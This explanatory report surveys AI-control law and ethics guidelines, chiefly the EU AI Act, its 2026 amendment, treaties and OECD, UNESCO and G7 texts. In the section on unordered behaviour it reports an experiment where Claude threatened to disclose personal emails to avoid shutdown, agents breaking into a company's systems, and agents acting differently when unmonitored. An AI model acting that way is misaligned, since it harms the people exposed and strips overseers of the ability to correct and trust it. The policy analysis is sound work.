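# Laws and guidelines for keeping AI under human control: what exists, what has been adopted and what it covers

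## Kinds of rule and what it means for one to be adopted

Laws and guidelines for keeping artificial intelligence under human control are meant to ensure that people can direct, correct and switch off AI systems. Parliaments pass some, governments negotiate others with one another, committees of engineers write some as technical standards, and companies sign a few voluntarily. Statements of ethical principle for AI began to multiply after 2016. The European Union's AI Act, often called the first comprehensive AI law, followed in 2024. Since then, much of the debate has shifted to the most capable models and to AI systems that act for long periods without human direction.

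Before considering what a rule says, a reader needs to know whether anyone can enforce it and whether it has started to apply, and headlines are unreliable on both points.

### The kinds of instrument

A rule is binding if it creates duties that a court or an authority can enforce. Non-binding rules rely on consent and reputation. The clearest example of a binding rule is a statute, a law that a legislature passes, such as the EU's AI Act. The Act's official title includes the word "regulation", which in EU usage means that it binds people and companies in every member state directly, without national laws to implement it.

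A treaty binds the states that join it and affects companies only through what those states then do. The main example for AI is the framework convention of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation that is separate from the EU and larger. According to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, the EU declared when ratifying the treaty that it would apply the treaty's principles to private companies through the AI Act. An executive order is a president's instruction to the government's own agencies, and it can be made and undone quickly. President Biden signed one in October 2023 that required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

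A technical standard is a detailed specification that a standards body agrees on. For example, ISO/IEC 42001 sets out how an organisation should manage its AI systems. Standards are voluntary, but EU law gives a special effect to "harmonised" standards, which European standards bodies write at the request of the European Commission, the EU's executive. A company that meets a harmonised standard has a "presumption of conformity", which means authorities treat it as obeying the law on the points the standard covers unless someone shows otherwise. For most companies, this makes following the standard the obvious way to comply.

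A code of practice is similar but has less legal effect. The EU has one for general-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, which can do many kinds of task and which others build into their products. The code sets out how developers can meet the AI Act's duties. The EU's legislators wrote in the preamble to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act, that codes of practice "have limited legal effect" and grant no presumption of conformity. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) write in *Regulating AI Agents* that following the code does earn that presumption. A developer may cite the code to argue that it has complied, but the Commission may reject the argument.

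Guidelines explain how an authority interprets a law. The Commission has issued guidelines on what counts as an "AI system", and Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, tells companies that these are not legally binding. Companies still tend to follow guidelines closely, because the people who write them often help decide whether to open a case.

The last kind of rule is the voluntary accord, such as the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" that six American technology companies signed at the White House in September 2026. President Trump called it "morally binding", but Duball found that nobody had announced a way to enforce it, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Such an accord can still change what companies do. The signatories are to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December, according to Stan (2026) in *White House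 says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

### From proposal to enforcement

The 2026 amendment to the AI Act is a convenient law to follow through its stages, because it went through them fast. The Commission proposed it in November 2025, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a law firm's account, records. The European Parliament voted for it on 16 June 2026, and the Council, where the governments of the member states sit, on 29 June. The presidents of the two bodies signed it on 8 July, which completed its adoption. The EU published it on 24 July, and on 27 July it entered into force, meaning that it now existed as law. (The US Congress has a stage before all of these. A member may circulate a "discussion draft" for comment without introducing it as a bill, and such a text can attract a good deal of press while having no legal standing whatever.)

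A law can enter into force before all its duties apply, because the law itself may set later dates for some of them. The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. Its main duties concern high-risk AI systems, meaning those used in listed sensitive areas such as hiring or policing and those that serve as safety parts of regulated products. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but six days before that date the amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed areas and 2 August 2028 for the products. The European Union said it did this because the technical standards were late and national authorities were not yet in place. So a company that sells software for sorting job applications in France does not yet have to design that software so that a person can oversee it, even though the Act has been in force for more than two years. Other parts of the Act do apply. Steptoe's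 *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* (2026), another law firm's summary, lists the bans on certain practices, the duties on general-purpose models and most of the transparency duties.

A duty may not cover every system even after its start date. High-risk systems already on the EU market when the duties begin will be exempt unless their design changes significantly, and the exemption includes new units of an unchanged product. Systems intended for public authorities are the exception and must comply by 2 August 2030.

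Enforcement is a further stage, and it depends more on institutions than on the wording of the rules. A regulator needs the power to demand documents and impose fines, and enough staff who understand the technology to know what to ask for. In the amendment's preamble, the EU's legislators call on the Commission to give its AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, enough permanent technical staff. This suggests they were not sure the office had them.

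A state signs a treaty to signal intent and later ratifies it to consent to be bound. The treaty enters into force only after enough ratifications. The Council of Europe's convention needs five, at least three of them from the organisation's own member states (Wahl, *Anniversary of CoE's AI Convention*). In late October 2026 the Dutch Treaty Database showed 21 signatories, including the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan, but only one ratification, by the EU. The EU is not a member of the Council of Europe, so its ratification does not count toward the three required from member states. The Council of Europe (2026) describes the convention as the first legally binding international treaty of its kind, which is a fair description of the type of instrument, but on that record it did not yet bind anyone.

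### Who owes the duty

Suppose one company trains a large language model, a second builds a recruitment tool on it, and a supermarket chain uses the tool to sort applicants. All three can affect whether an applicant is wrongly rejected, and AI laws divide the legal duties among them.

The European Commission's *Article 3*, an online copy of that part of the AI Act, defines a provider as whoever develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name, whether or not it charges for it. The first two companies are both providers, one of a model and the other of a system. The supermarket is a deployer because it uses an AI system under its own authority. American laws on the most capable models usually use the term "developer" instead, which roughly describes the first company.

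The Act also covers importers, distributors and some manufacturers. According to the text in the legal archive ETO AGORA, it applies to providers and deployers based outside the EU if people use the system's output in the EU. But someone who uses an AI system for personal, non-professional purposes is not a deployer. Much of the malicious use that worries people is by individuals like this, and the relevant law for them is ordinary criminal law.

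A company's role can also change. If the supermarket turned a general-purpose assistant that nobody had sold for recruitment into a recruitment tool, the supermarket would become the provider of a high-risk system. The original provider would then have to help, for instance by providing technical documentation and a list of known failures, unless it had clearly specified that customers should not adapt the product in this way. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the division of labour has a deeper weakness, because neither company can manage the risk alone. The company that trained the model knows most about how it behaves, while the company that uses it knows most about the setting.

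That weakness grows with AI agents, which are AI systems that pursue a goal over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a payment account, with little human direction. In 2025 the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run a small office shop, with instructions to choose stock, set prices and make a profit. Claude found suppliers and adjusted its stock to what employees liked, but it also sold metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to people who asked. A later version, installed at the *Wall Street Journal*, lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation and ordered live fish. The losses built up over weeks of small decisions, most of which nobody had reviewed, rather than from any single output.

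The European Commission lists 68 definitions under Article 3 of the Act, and none of them defines an agent. The Act still covers most agents, because its definition of an AI system includes machines that operate "with varying levels of autonomy". Whether the heavier duties apply to an agent depends on whether the rule concerns a use or a model.

### Rules about uses and rules about models

Whether a system is high-risk depends on its intended use. The recruitment tool is in the high-risk category because it is meant for hiring, but the same underlying model sold as a writing aid would not be. Lawmakers took this approach from product safety law, and it works well for a product with one purpose. A general-purpose agent has no single purpose, and its provider could try to escape the category by declaring that the agent is not for hiring or policing. Draft guidelines that the Commission published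 in May 2026 would make this harder. As Gardhouse and colleagues summarise them, a general-purpose system counts as high-risk unless its provider consistently excludes the high-risk uses in its instructions, contracts and terms of service. A disclaimer does not help if the rest of the material shows that such uses are feasible and foreseeable.

A rule about a model applies to the model itself, whatever anyone later builds on it. The AI Act puts extra duties on the providers of models with "systemic risk", meaning large-scale risk from the capabilities of the most advanced models. One argument for such rules is that training a model once not to produce forbidden material is more efficient and more reliable than asking a thousand companies downstream to filter it out. The argument against relying on them alone is that a model's developer cannot foresee every combination of tools and permissions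 that customers will give it. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research or prototyping before they reach the market, so the model rules may not yet apply when an agent misbehaves inside the laboratory.

### Malicious use and behaviour nobody ordered

Malicious use is the use of AI to cause harm intentionally. One example is "nudification" apps, which turn an ordinary picture of someone into a realistic nude without that person's consent. The EU's ban on them began to apply on 2 December 2026. It covers anyone who deploys an AI system to make such images, the provider of a system built to make them, and the provider of any other system that predictably produces them because it lacks reasonable safeguards.

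The legal term "misuse" is broader than this. Under Article 3 of the AI Act, "reasonably foreseeable misuse" means any predictable use outside a system's intended purpose, with or without bad intent. A nurse who asks a scheduling assistant for medical advice misuses it in the legal sense.

Autonomous behaviour that nobody ordered is a different problem. In another of Anthropic's experiments, described by Gardhouse and colleagues, Claude worked in a simulated company with access to its internal email and a broad goal, such as promoting American industrial competitiveness. Claude learned from the emails that the company's leaders planned to shut it down, and reasoned that it could not pursue its goal once it was offline. Without being asked to, it threatened to disclose personal information it had found in the emails unless the shutdown was called off. The test was contrived, but that is a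 much weaker objection since July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of a real company, the AI platform Hugging Face.

The two problems can occur together. The office workers who talked Claude into discounts were exploiting it, though harmlessly, and they succeeded because its judgement was poor. The problems still need different remedies. A ban with a penalty can deter a person who wants to avoid the penalty. Nobody intended the blackmail, so there is no intention to punish, and the law has to apply to the people who trained the system, gave it access to the email and could have stopped it.

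### Three senses of human control

"Human control" can mean that a person decides each case. For example, a bank's software may recommend refusing a loan, but the refusal takes effect only if a loan officer agrees. Human control can also mean that the software acts by itself while a person supervises and can intervene, like an operator who watches a fleet of delivery robots and can press a stop button. Laws usually call this human oversight, but some also use that phrase for case-by-case decisions, which causes confusion. Finally, human control can mean that an institution can stop the technology. Under the AI Act, a "withdrawal" keeps a system in the supply chain from reaching the market, and a "recall" takes a system out of service after deployers already have it.

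Each kind of control has a different weakness. An agent may take hundreds of small actions an hour, so a person who must approve every one will either slow it to a human pace or stop reading the requests. Supervision depends on seeing how the system really behaves, and Gardhouse and colleagues cite research indicating that agents can appear to follow instructions when they expect monitoring and act differently when they do not. A recall works well for a service that runs on its provider's own computers, but there may be no one who could carry it out for a model whose files thousands of people have downloaded.

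Not all of these rules address both problems. Having a person decide each case or supervise the system protects against a machine that goes wrong, but it assumes that this person means well. The user of a nudification app means harm and is in full control, since he chooses the photograph, looks at the result and can stop at any time. A safeguard that the provider built in can hinder him, as can an authority with the power to take the app off the market.

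## Ethics guidelines without legal force

Much of the wording that laws now use for human control comes from documents that are not legally binding. Four have been particularly influential: the OECD's principles, a UNESCO recommendation, guidelines by an EU expert group, and a G7 code of conduct. All four support keeping people in charge of AI, but they differ on what that involves.

### What the four texts recommend

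The OECD is an organisation of 38 mostly wealthy democracies. Its ministers adopted the *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* on 22 May 2019, and a month later the leaders of the G20, which includes China and India, welcomed principles drawn from it. The OECD last revised the text in May 2024. It recommends that those who develop or run AI systems put safeguards in place, "such as capacity for human agency and oversight", including against intentional misuse. The 2019 version had "human determination" instead of "human agency and oversight". The revision also added that mechanisms should exist to make sure that systems that risk causing undue harm or "exhibit undesired behaviour" can be "overridden, repaired, and/or decommissioned safely as needed". But these mechanisms need only exist "as appropriate", and the OECD does not explain who decides which behaviour is undesired.

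UNESCO's *Recommendation on the ethics of artificial intelligence* is firmer. All 193 member states of UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, supported its adoption on 23 November 2021, according to UNESCO New Zealand's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence Recommendation*. The United States was not a member at the time. The states agreed that people may choose to cede control to an AI system in limited contexts, but that such a system "can never replace ultimate human responsibility and accountability". They also agreed that "final human determination should apply" to decisions that are irreversible, hard to reverse or a matter of life and death. A later paragraph is softer: "As a rule, life and death decisions should not be ceded to AI systems."

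The difference between those two sentences matters for some ordinary machines. An implanted defibrillator, for example, might use AI to recognise a dangerous heart rhythm. It has to give a shock within seconds, so no doctor can approve the shock first. The first sentence appears to rule this device out, while the words "as a rule" in the second could allow it. UNESCO's members did not specify how wide this exception is.

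Fifty-two experts appointed by the European Commission in 2018 wrote the EU's guidelines. They published the final version in April 2019, after revising a draft in response to more than 500 submissions, according to the Commission's impact assessment for the AI Act. The Commission welcomed the guidelines, but no government adopted them. According to the Commission's web page for the *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI*, the first of seven requirements is "human agency and oversight", which developers can achieve through "human-in-the-loop, human-on-the-loop, and human-in-command approaches". Human-in-the-loop roughly means control case by case, and human-on-the-loop means supervision. A human in command oversees the system's activity as a whole, including its effects on society, and decides when to use it, if at all. For example, a hospital director exercises this kind of command by refusing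 to buy a diagnostic system.

The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* dates from October 2023. The leaders of the G7, a group of seven large democracies, welcomed the code in a joint statement and committed to reviewing it as the technology changes (G7, 2023). The code is for organisations that develop the most advanced models, and it does not contain the words "human oversight". The G7 asks these developers to test their models before and after release for a list of dangers, such as help with biological weapons, offensive hacking and interference with critical infrastructure. The list includes the risk of models "making copies of themselves or 'self-replicating' or training other models". The code relies much more on what developers find out about a model in advance than on a person watching it work.

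These guidelines would treat the same case differently. For example, an AI agent that manages a company's servers might be about to delete the only copy of a customer database. Under UNESCO's wording, a person should decide first, because nobody can undo the deletion. The OECD's wording is easier to satisfy, because the company can argue that it did enough if someone was able to stop the agent, even if nobody was watching it. The EU's experts would accept either arrangement, depending on the risk. The G7 would place responsibility mainly on the developer, who should have tested how the model behaves when it has tools and should monitor for such incidents after release.

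### How anyone checks

The OECD says its recommendations are not legally binding but are a political commitment, with an expectation that governments "will do their best". Its digital policy committee must report within five years of the latest revision, and at least every ten years after that, on how governments are carrying out the AI principles. The first such report, by the OECD (2024), concluded that governments were implementing the principles, which remained fully relevant but needed updating. The committee that wrote the report had also proposed the principles. Ten years is also a long interval for this subject, since large language models did not exist in anything like their present form ten years ago.

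UNESCO's members are to apply the recommendation "on a voluntary basis". Global Partners Digital's *UNESCO’s Draft Recommendation on ethics and AI* (2021), an analysis by a human rights organisation, notes that many states insisted on this during the negotiations. UNESCO committed to developing a "readiness assessment" for interested governments. It measures how well prepared a country is in its laws, schools and infrastructure, and a poor result does not mean that the country has broken a commitment.

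Developers check their own compliance with the EU guidelines. The expert group attached a list of questions for this purpose, which companies tested until December 2019, and a revised version followed in July 2020. The G7 code originally came with no check, only a commitment to develop "monitoring tools and mechanisms" later. The G7's digital ministers endorsed the wider framework around the code on 1 December 2023 (Habuka and Socol de la Osa, *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process*). In February 2025, the OECD launched the promised tool, a questionnaire in which companies describe their own practices, and it publishes their answers. Outsiders can therefore compare what companies claim, but participation is voluntary and there is no penalty for a poor answer.

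### Agreement on words

By 2019 so many organisations had published AI principles that researchers began to count them. The best-known count is *Artificial Intelligence* (Jobin, Ienca and Vayena, 2019), a survey from ETH Zurich. It found 84 documents that an institution had issued, that referred to AI in the title or description, and that expressed a moral preference for some course of action. The researchers coded the contents by hand into eleven themes. The *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)* lists the results. Transparency appeared in 87% of the documents, justice and fairness in 81%, non-maleficence (avoiding harm) and responsibility in 71% each, and privacy in 56%. Freedom and autonomy appeared in 40%, dignity in 15%, and solidarity, the least common theme, in 7%.

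Human control is not among the survey's eleven themes. The closest is "freedom and autonomy", which concerns people's autonomy and appeared in fewer than half of the documents. The survey, which reflects the situation in 2019, therefore does not support officials' descriptions of human oversight as a matter of worldwide consensus.

Jobin and colleagues found that the documents differed on what each of the five leading principles meant, why it mattered, whom it applied to and how to put it into practice. On responsibility, for example, some named developers and others named institutions or the industry. They also disagreed on whether an AI system could be held accountable as a person is, or whether only humans could be. Two governments that both endorse "responsibility" may therefore disagree about who should pay when an AI agent deletes a database.

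The survey was presented as global, but it included only documents in English, German, French, Italian or Greek, which left out anything that existed only in Chinese, Japanese or Arabic. Its percentages are therefore safer to read as a picture of the Western discussion in 2019. That discussion was about software that recommends and classifies, and it barely covered agents.

### National guidelines for systems that act

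Governments began to fill that gap in 2025 and 2026, and Singapore has gone into the most practical detail. Its Infocomm Media Development Authority published the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. The framework is voluntary, although companies remain answerable under ordinary law for what their agents do. The authority advises them to restrict the tools and data an agent can reach before switching it on, and to choose in advance the points at which a person must approve the next step. Payments and permanent deletions are natural candidates. It also recommends that companies check that their human reviewers are still effective and aren't approving requests unread. The advice is close to UNESCO's rule on irreversible decisions, but in a form an engineer could implement. In the database case, the agent would have no permission to delete anything until someone agreed.

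India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology released the *India AI Governance Guidelines* in November 2025. They list loss of control as a risk of AI and call for human oversight, but they mainly describe the country's general approach to governing AI. One of their seven principles is "Innovation over Restraint". The drafting committee concluded that India did not currently need a separate AI law, since existing laws could deal with most harms, and that the government should fill gaps as they appeared.

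China has binding rules for some kinds of AI, but its *AI Safety Governance Framework* is guidance too. Version 2.0, published in September 2025, added the prevention of loss of control to the framework's basic principles, so concern about losing control of AI extends beyond Western governments and companies.

AI companies also write codes, some of which are instructions for the model itself. In September 2026 Microsoft published a draft *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, which places human control above capability, autonomy and finishing the task. Under the draft, a model must accept being shut down, and must fail at a task rather than get around the rules to complete it. THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* reports that the company was not yet using the draft in training and intended a revised version to guide development from 2027. In October 2026 OpenAI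 reorganised its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave. The company's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes the new foundation as "faithfulness to human intent", within firm boundaries that OpenAI sets and subject to human oversight. If the training works, such codes may affect a model's behaviour more directly than UNESCO's guidelines can. But the company that writes the code also judges whether the model follows it, and can change the code at any time.

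### Do guidelines delay law or prepare it?

Critics accuse companies and governments of "ethics washing", or publishing principles to look responsible and make legislation seem unnecessary. The consultant Roger Clarke argues that many organisations issued principles to calm public concern. He merged 30 sets of principles into a list of 50 and checked how many of the 50 each document contained. Almost all covered very little of the list. The EU expert group's guidelines covered the most, with 37.

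The EU guidelines drew criticism even from inside the group of 52 experts that wrote them. Access Now, a digital rights organisation with a member in the group, supported the guidelines in *Laying down the law on AI* but warned that a voluntary framework could only be a first step. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger, another member, was much harsher in the newspaper *Der Tagesspiegel* in April 2019. He had spent months helping to draft "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never permit, including autonomous weapons, the scoring of citizens by the state, and AI that people can no longer understand and control. By his account, members from industry objected, and the published text had only "critical concerns".

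Defenders of guidelines reply that legislators need concepts, and that guidelines supply ones people have already debated. One way to test this is to trace the phrase "stop button". In the checklist at the end of the 2019 guidelines, the expert group asked developers whether they had provided a stop button or some procedure for safely aborting an operation. In February 2020 the European Commission published a white paper on a future AI law and based its proposed requirements partly on the guidelines. The white paper repeated the group's sentence that human oversight helps ensure that AI does not undermine human autonomy, and its examples of oversight included a driverless car with "a stop button or procedure". The phrase then appeared in the AI Act, where Article 14, on human oversight, provides for a person to be able to interrupt a high-risk system "through a 'stop' button or a similar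 procedure".

A question that developers were free to ignore thus became a legal requirement. This is good evidence for the reply, but EU machinery law had required emergency stop devices on factory equipment long before 2019, so the experts may well have taken the idea from binding law.

The definition of an AI system is a better example, because everything else in the EU AI Act depends on it. In November 2023 the OECD revised its non-binding definition to cover a machine-based system that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". This definition helped to settle which systems the Act covers. The Act uses the same words, and in *Recital 12* the EU's legislators explain that they wanted to align the definition closely with the work of international organisations.

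Other parts of the guidelines stayed voluntary. The EU AI Act's *Recital 27 Principles for trustworthy and ethical AI* restates all seven of the expert group's principles, calls them "non-binding", and offers them as a basis for codes of conduct.

Developers who ignored the stop-button question in 2019 broke no AI law, and that is still true today because the duty begins in December 2027 at the earliest. The guidelines did not cause most of this delay. The Commission proposed the Act two years after they appeared, and negotiation, preparation and the recent postponement account for the other six and a half years. Guidelines are more plausibly a cause of delay in countries where no bill followed. India's government has openly said that it prefers guidelines for now. The G7 presented its code for companies to follow "while governments develop more enduring and/or detailed" rules, but some of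 those governments have yet to produce any.

The complaint about content has held up better than the one about timing. The EU has since turned one of the three red lines Metzinger described into law by making social scoring illegal from February 2025. The AI Act does not cover autonomous weapons, because it does not apply to military systems, and it does not ban AI that people can no longer understand and control.

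## The EU AI Act: structure, dates and enforcement

The EU AI Act bases its requirements for human control on an AI system's class, and it requires very little for most systems. It contains no general rule that people must be able to control AI.

### How the Act sorts AI

The European Commission's overview, *AI Act*, describes four levels of risk. The highest level covers nine banned practices, such as social scoring and reading employees' emotions. High-risk systems are legal, but providers must manage each system's risks throughout its life, test its accuracy, keep technical documentation and design it so that a person can oversee it. Some other systems carry only transparency duties, so that people know when they are dealing with a machine or looking at synthetic content. The remaining systems, such as spam filters, carry almost no duties. Companies only have to support their staff in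 learning about AI, whereas before the 2026 amendment they had to ensure that staff knew enough about it.

The Act has a separate chapter on general-purpose models, which the Commission's original proposal lacked. Providers must document these models and give information about them to the companies that build on them. Providers of models with systemic risk have further duties. One product can fall into several of these categories.

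An AI system can be classed as high-risk in two ways. The first covers AI that is a product, or a safety component of a product, under certain EU product laws, if an outside body has to assess the product before sale. The European Union narrowed this category in 2026. A component now counts if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. Features that only add convenience do not count, such as lift software that guesses which floor to wait at. Software that decides whether the lift doors can close safely would count. The amendment also largely removed machinery, including factory robots, from the Act's direct scope. The Commission must instead add matching requirements to EU machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028.

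The second route is Annex III, a list of uses in eight areas, including hiring, education and the administration of justice. A system on the list can be exempt from the high-risk class if its role is minor. The law firm William Fry describes four grounds for this exemption, the first of which covers narrow procedural tasks. Systems that profile people never qualify. A provider that relies on the exemption must write down its reasoning and register the system in an EU database.

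### One agent, two jobs

Suppose a software company sells an insurer an AI agent that can read email, fill in web forms and make phone calls. The insurer's sales team uses it to book trips, and the personnel department uses it to sort job applications.

Booking trips is not on the list. McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight*, another law firm's guide, lists purely logistical functions that do not shape outcomes as likely to fall outside the high-risk class. If the agent phones a hotel, though, the provider must have designed it to inform the clerk that it is an AI, unless this is obvious. The transparency duties have applied since 2 August 2026. The Commission published its guidelines on them only on 20 July (Piñeiro, 2026, *La Comisión publica directrices sobre las obligaciones de transparencia para los proveedores*).

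The high-risk uses listed for recruitment include filtering applications and evaluating candidates, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. Even if a recruiter makes the final decision, a system may still be high-risk if its output heavily influences which candidates advance, according to DLA Piper's *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI*. The exemption for minor tasks is also unlikely to apply, because it excludes systems that profile people, and ranking people by their CVs usually involves profiling.

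The software is the same in both departments, so its class depends on its "intended purpose", which the Act defines as the use the provider specifies in its instructions, advertising, statements and technical documentation. If the company sells the agent only as a travel assistant, the agent is not high-risk, and an insurer that turns it into a recruitment tool takes on the provider's duties. If the company sells it for both jobs, the whole agent is high-risk, even when it only books flights, so the company has a reason to sell two separate products.

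The most common kind of agent, one sold as an assistant for general office work, is also the hardest to classify. DLA Piper (2026) reads the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) as in effect presuming that such an agent is high-risk. The firm warns that this may set a high bar, since many providers openly advertise their general-purpose products for recruitment or legal research. But a provider can avoid the classification by consistently excluding high-risk uses in writing. The draft does not require providers to block those uses technically, so an agent that would sort CVs on request can still stay outside the high-risk class.

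Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. The Commission planned to adopt the final guidelines by the end of 2026, according to the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026).

Whatever the agent's risk class, the developer of its underlying language model must meet the obligations for general-purpose models. If the personnel department also used the agent to infer employees' moods from video calls, that use would be illegal no matter how well someone supervised it.

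### The timetable after the 2026 amendment

The amendment, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 (the Digital Omnibus on AI), moved some of the dates. Most of the dates below come from the Official Journal text and *AI Act*, a European Parliament Research briefing for members of the Parliament.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first eight bans and the general provisions |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties on providers of general-purpose models, and penalties other than fines on those providers |
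| 2 August 2026 | Most transparency duties, and the Commission's powers to enforce the model rules |
| 2 December 2026 | The ban on AI that makes sexual images of people without consent or child sexual abuse material; marking of synthetic content by systems on the market before 2 August 2026 |
| 2 August 2027 | Model duties for models on the market before 2 August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for the uses listed in Annex III |
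| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products |
| 2 August 2030 | High-risk duties for existing systems intended for public authorities |
| 31 December 2030 | High-risk duties for AI in the EU's large border and justice databases, if on the market before 2 August 2027 |

*Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), guidance from AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator, explains that the postponement for synthetic content applies only to the duty to mark it, and only for systems already on the market. Companies that publish deepfakes or run chatbots got no extra time to comply.

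The exemption for existing high-risk systems is harder to apply, because it ends once a system undergoes "significant changes" in its design. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's summary, uses "substantially modified" instead, but the Act defines "substantial modification" separately. The exemption covers a "type and model" of system, which is clear enough for products such as lifts. Its meaning is less clear for an agent whose provider replaces the underlying language model every few months but keeps the product's name and instructions the same. A new model could completely change the agent's behaviour, so there is a good argument that replacing it is a significant change, but the amendment does not settle the question.

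A provider also has an incentive to launch early. A hiring agent that first goes on sale in November 2027 could stay on the market for years without meeting the high-risk requirements, as long as its design does not change and it is not intended for use by public authorities. The bans apply regardless of when a system was launched.

### Why the dates moved

The Act's requirements for high-risk systems are broad. Accuracy, for example, must be "appropriate". The EU left the details to two private standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, whose members are the national standards organisations of European countries. The Commission asked them for standards in May 2023 and set a deadline of April 2025. They missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. European Parliament Research reports that the first harmonised standard, on how providers should manage quality within their organisations, appeared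 in October 2026. The others were still in development.

The European Union argued in the amendment's preamble that keeping the August 2026 date before standards and working national authorities were in place would have raised costs without good reason and risked making the duties less effective. In July 2025, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, had called for a two-year pause.

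In November 2025, more than 100 civil society organisations and trade unions opposed the wider package of digital reforms that included the delay to the high-risk duties, because they saw the package as a rollback of digital rights. The EU's data protection authorities, which the legislators consulted, also expressed concern about the delay.

The disagreement is partly about whether a company can comply without a standard. Legally it can, because the requirements are in the Act itself. A large company with its own lawyers and engineers could have met the original date, at some expense. A small company would have had to guess what "appropriate" accuracy meant, and authorities in different countries might have interpreted it differently. The case for some delay was reasonable, but much stronger for small companies than for large ones, and the amendment gives both the same dates.

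Gardhouse and colleagues note that the committee writing the standards draws its members largely from industry, and that academics and civil society groups take little part. Companies that benefit from late standards therefore have a large share in writing them. Although this isn't evidence that anyone stalled on purpose, it is a reason for the Commission to have an alternative ready. If the standards process fails, the Commission can issue binding "common specifications" itself. Unless the legislators postpone the duties again, they will begin in December 2027 whether or not the standards are ready.

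### Who checks AI systems

Most high-risk systems go on sale without approval from any authority. The provider decides which class its system belongs to, assesses whether it meets the requirements, signs a declaration that it does and registers the system. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) points out that, among the uses in Annex III, only biometric systems such as face recognition need an outside assessment. The provider of the hiring agent would therefore assess its own system. Outside assessment is more common for regulated products, though the amendment confirms that manufacturers may still assess their own products where the product laws already allow it.

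National market surveillance authorities, often the same bodies that check toys or electrical goods, supervise the systems after that. They can demand documents and training data, inspect premises without warning and, under certain conditions, see the source code. They can also re-examine a system that its provider has declared not to be high-risk, and order a company to withdraw or recall a system.

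The AI Office, which is part of the Commission, instead supervises two kinds of systems: those whose provider, or another company in the same group, also developed the general-purpose model inside, and those that are part of very large online platforms or search engines. The first kind has exceptions, including AI in regulated products and in the administration of justice. If the company that sells the hiring agent trained the underlying model, the AI Office supervises the agent. If it rents a model from someone else, a national authority supervises the agent and the AI Office supervises the model. A national authority supervises the insurer in both cases. If the agent starts rejecting every applicant over 50, the authorities may first have to work out whether the fault lies in the model, the agent or the insurer's instructions.

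For the systems it supervises, the AI Office can enter business premises, copy records and seal rooms, with help from national police if a company obstructs it. It can close a case by making the company's promises legally binding. It can also impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover until a company complies. A national authority that suspects a breach can ask the AI Office to act, and the office has up to four months to say whether it will, during which an agent could keep sorting thousands of applications a week.

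Fines for AI systems are capped at €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover for the banned practices, and at €15 million or 3% for most other breaches. In each case the cap is the higher of the two amounts, except for small companies, where it is the lower.

### The Commission's powers over models

Only the Commission can enforce the rules on general-purpose models. Those rules began to apply in August 2025, but the Commission could not fine anyone for breaking them until 2 August 2026.

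The Commission can begin by demanding documents and information from the provider under Article 91. If the answers are not enough to judge whether the provider has complied, or if the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so under Article 92. The provider must give access to the model, which can include its source code. A panel of independent scientists can also prompt an investigation by sending the Commission a formal alert. Under Article 93, the Commission can then require the provider to comply, to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

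Article 101 sets the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, that is €300 million. Providers can be fined for refusing access for an evaluation or for giving misleading information. The ban on misleading information matters because much of the system depends on what providers report about themselves.

The Commission has a good deal of choice in how it uses these powers. The Act requires the responsible authority to take measures such as a recall when a high-risk system causes a serious incident, but Gardhouse and colleagues observe that when a model causes one, the Commission may decide whether to intervene at all. By late November 2026, the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about safety incidents, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

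Model providers have no harmonised standard to follow because the Commission had not requested one by October 2026. The Commission directs them to the code of practice instead. Gardhouse and colleagues say 24 providers had signed it, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but Meta had refused.

### Whether this is enough for agents

Gardhouse and colleagues argue that self-assessment and a shortage of resources make the Act weak against the risks of AI agents, partly because providers have to make judgements that even experts find difficult. They cite a March 2023 study in which experts could not settle the class of nearly 40% of 106 uses of AI. The study predates the final Act, so the share may be lower now, but their own examples are still hard to classify. An agent that trains employees on the job, for instance, might or might not count as vocational education, which is a listed area.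 Even when a provider knows its agent is high-risk, the standards give methods for measuring accuracy but don't specify what level is sufficient.

A customer can also make an agent more dangerous after its provider has assessed it, by giving it new tools or permissions. But the agent's risk class may stay the same because its intended purpose has not changed.

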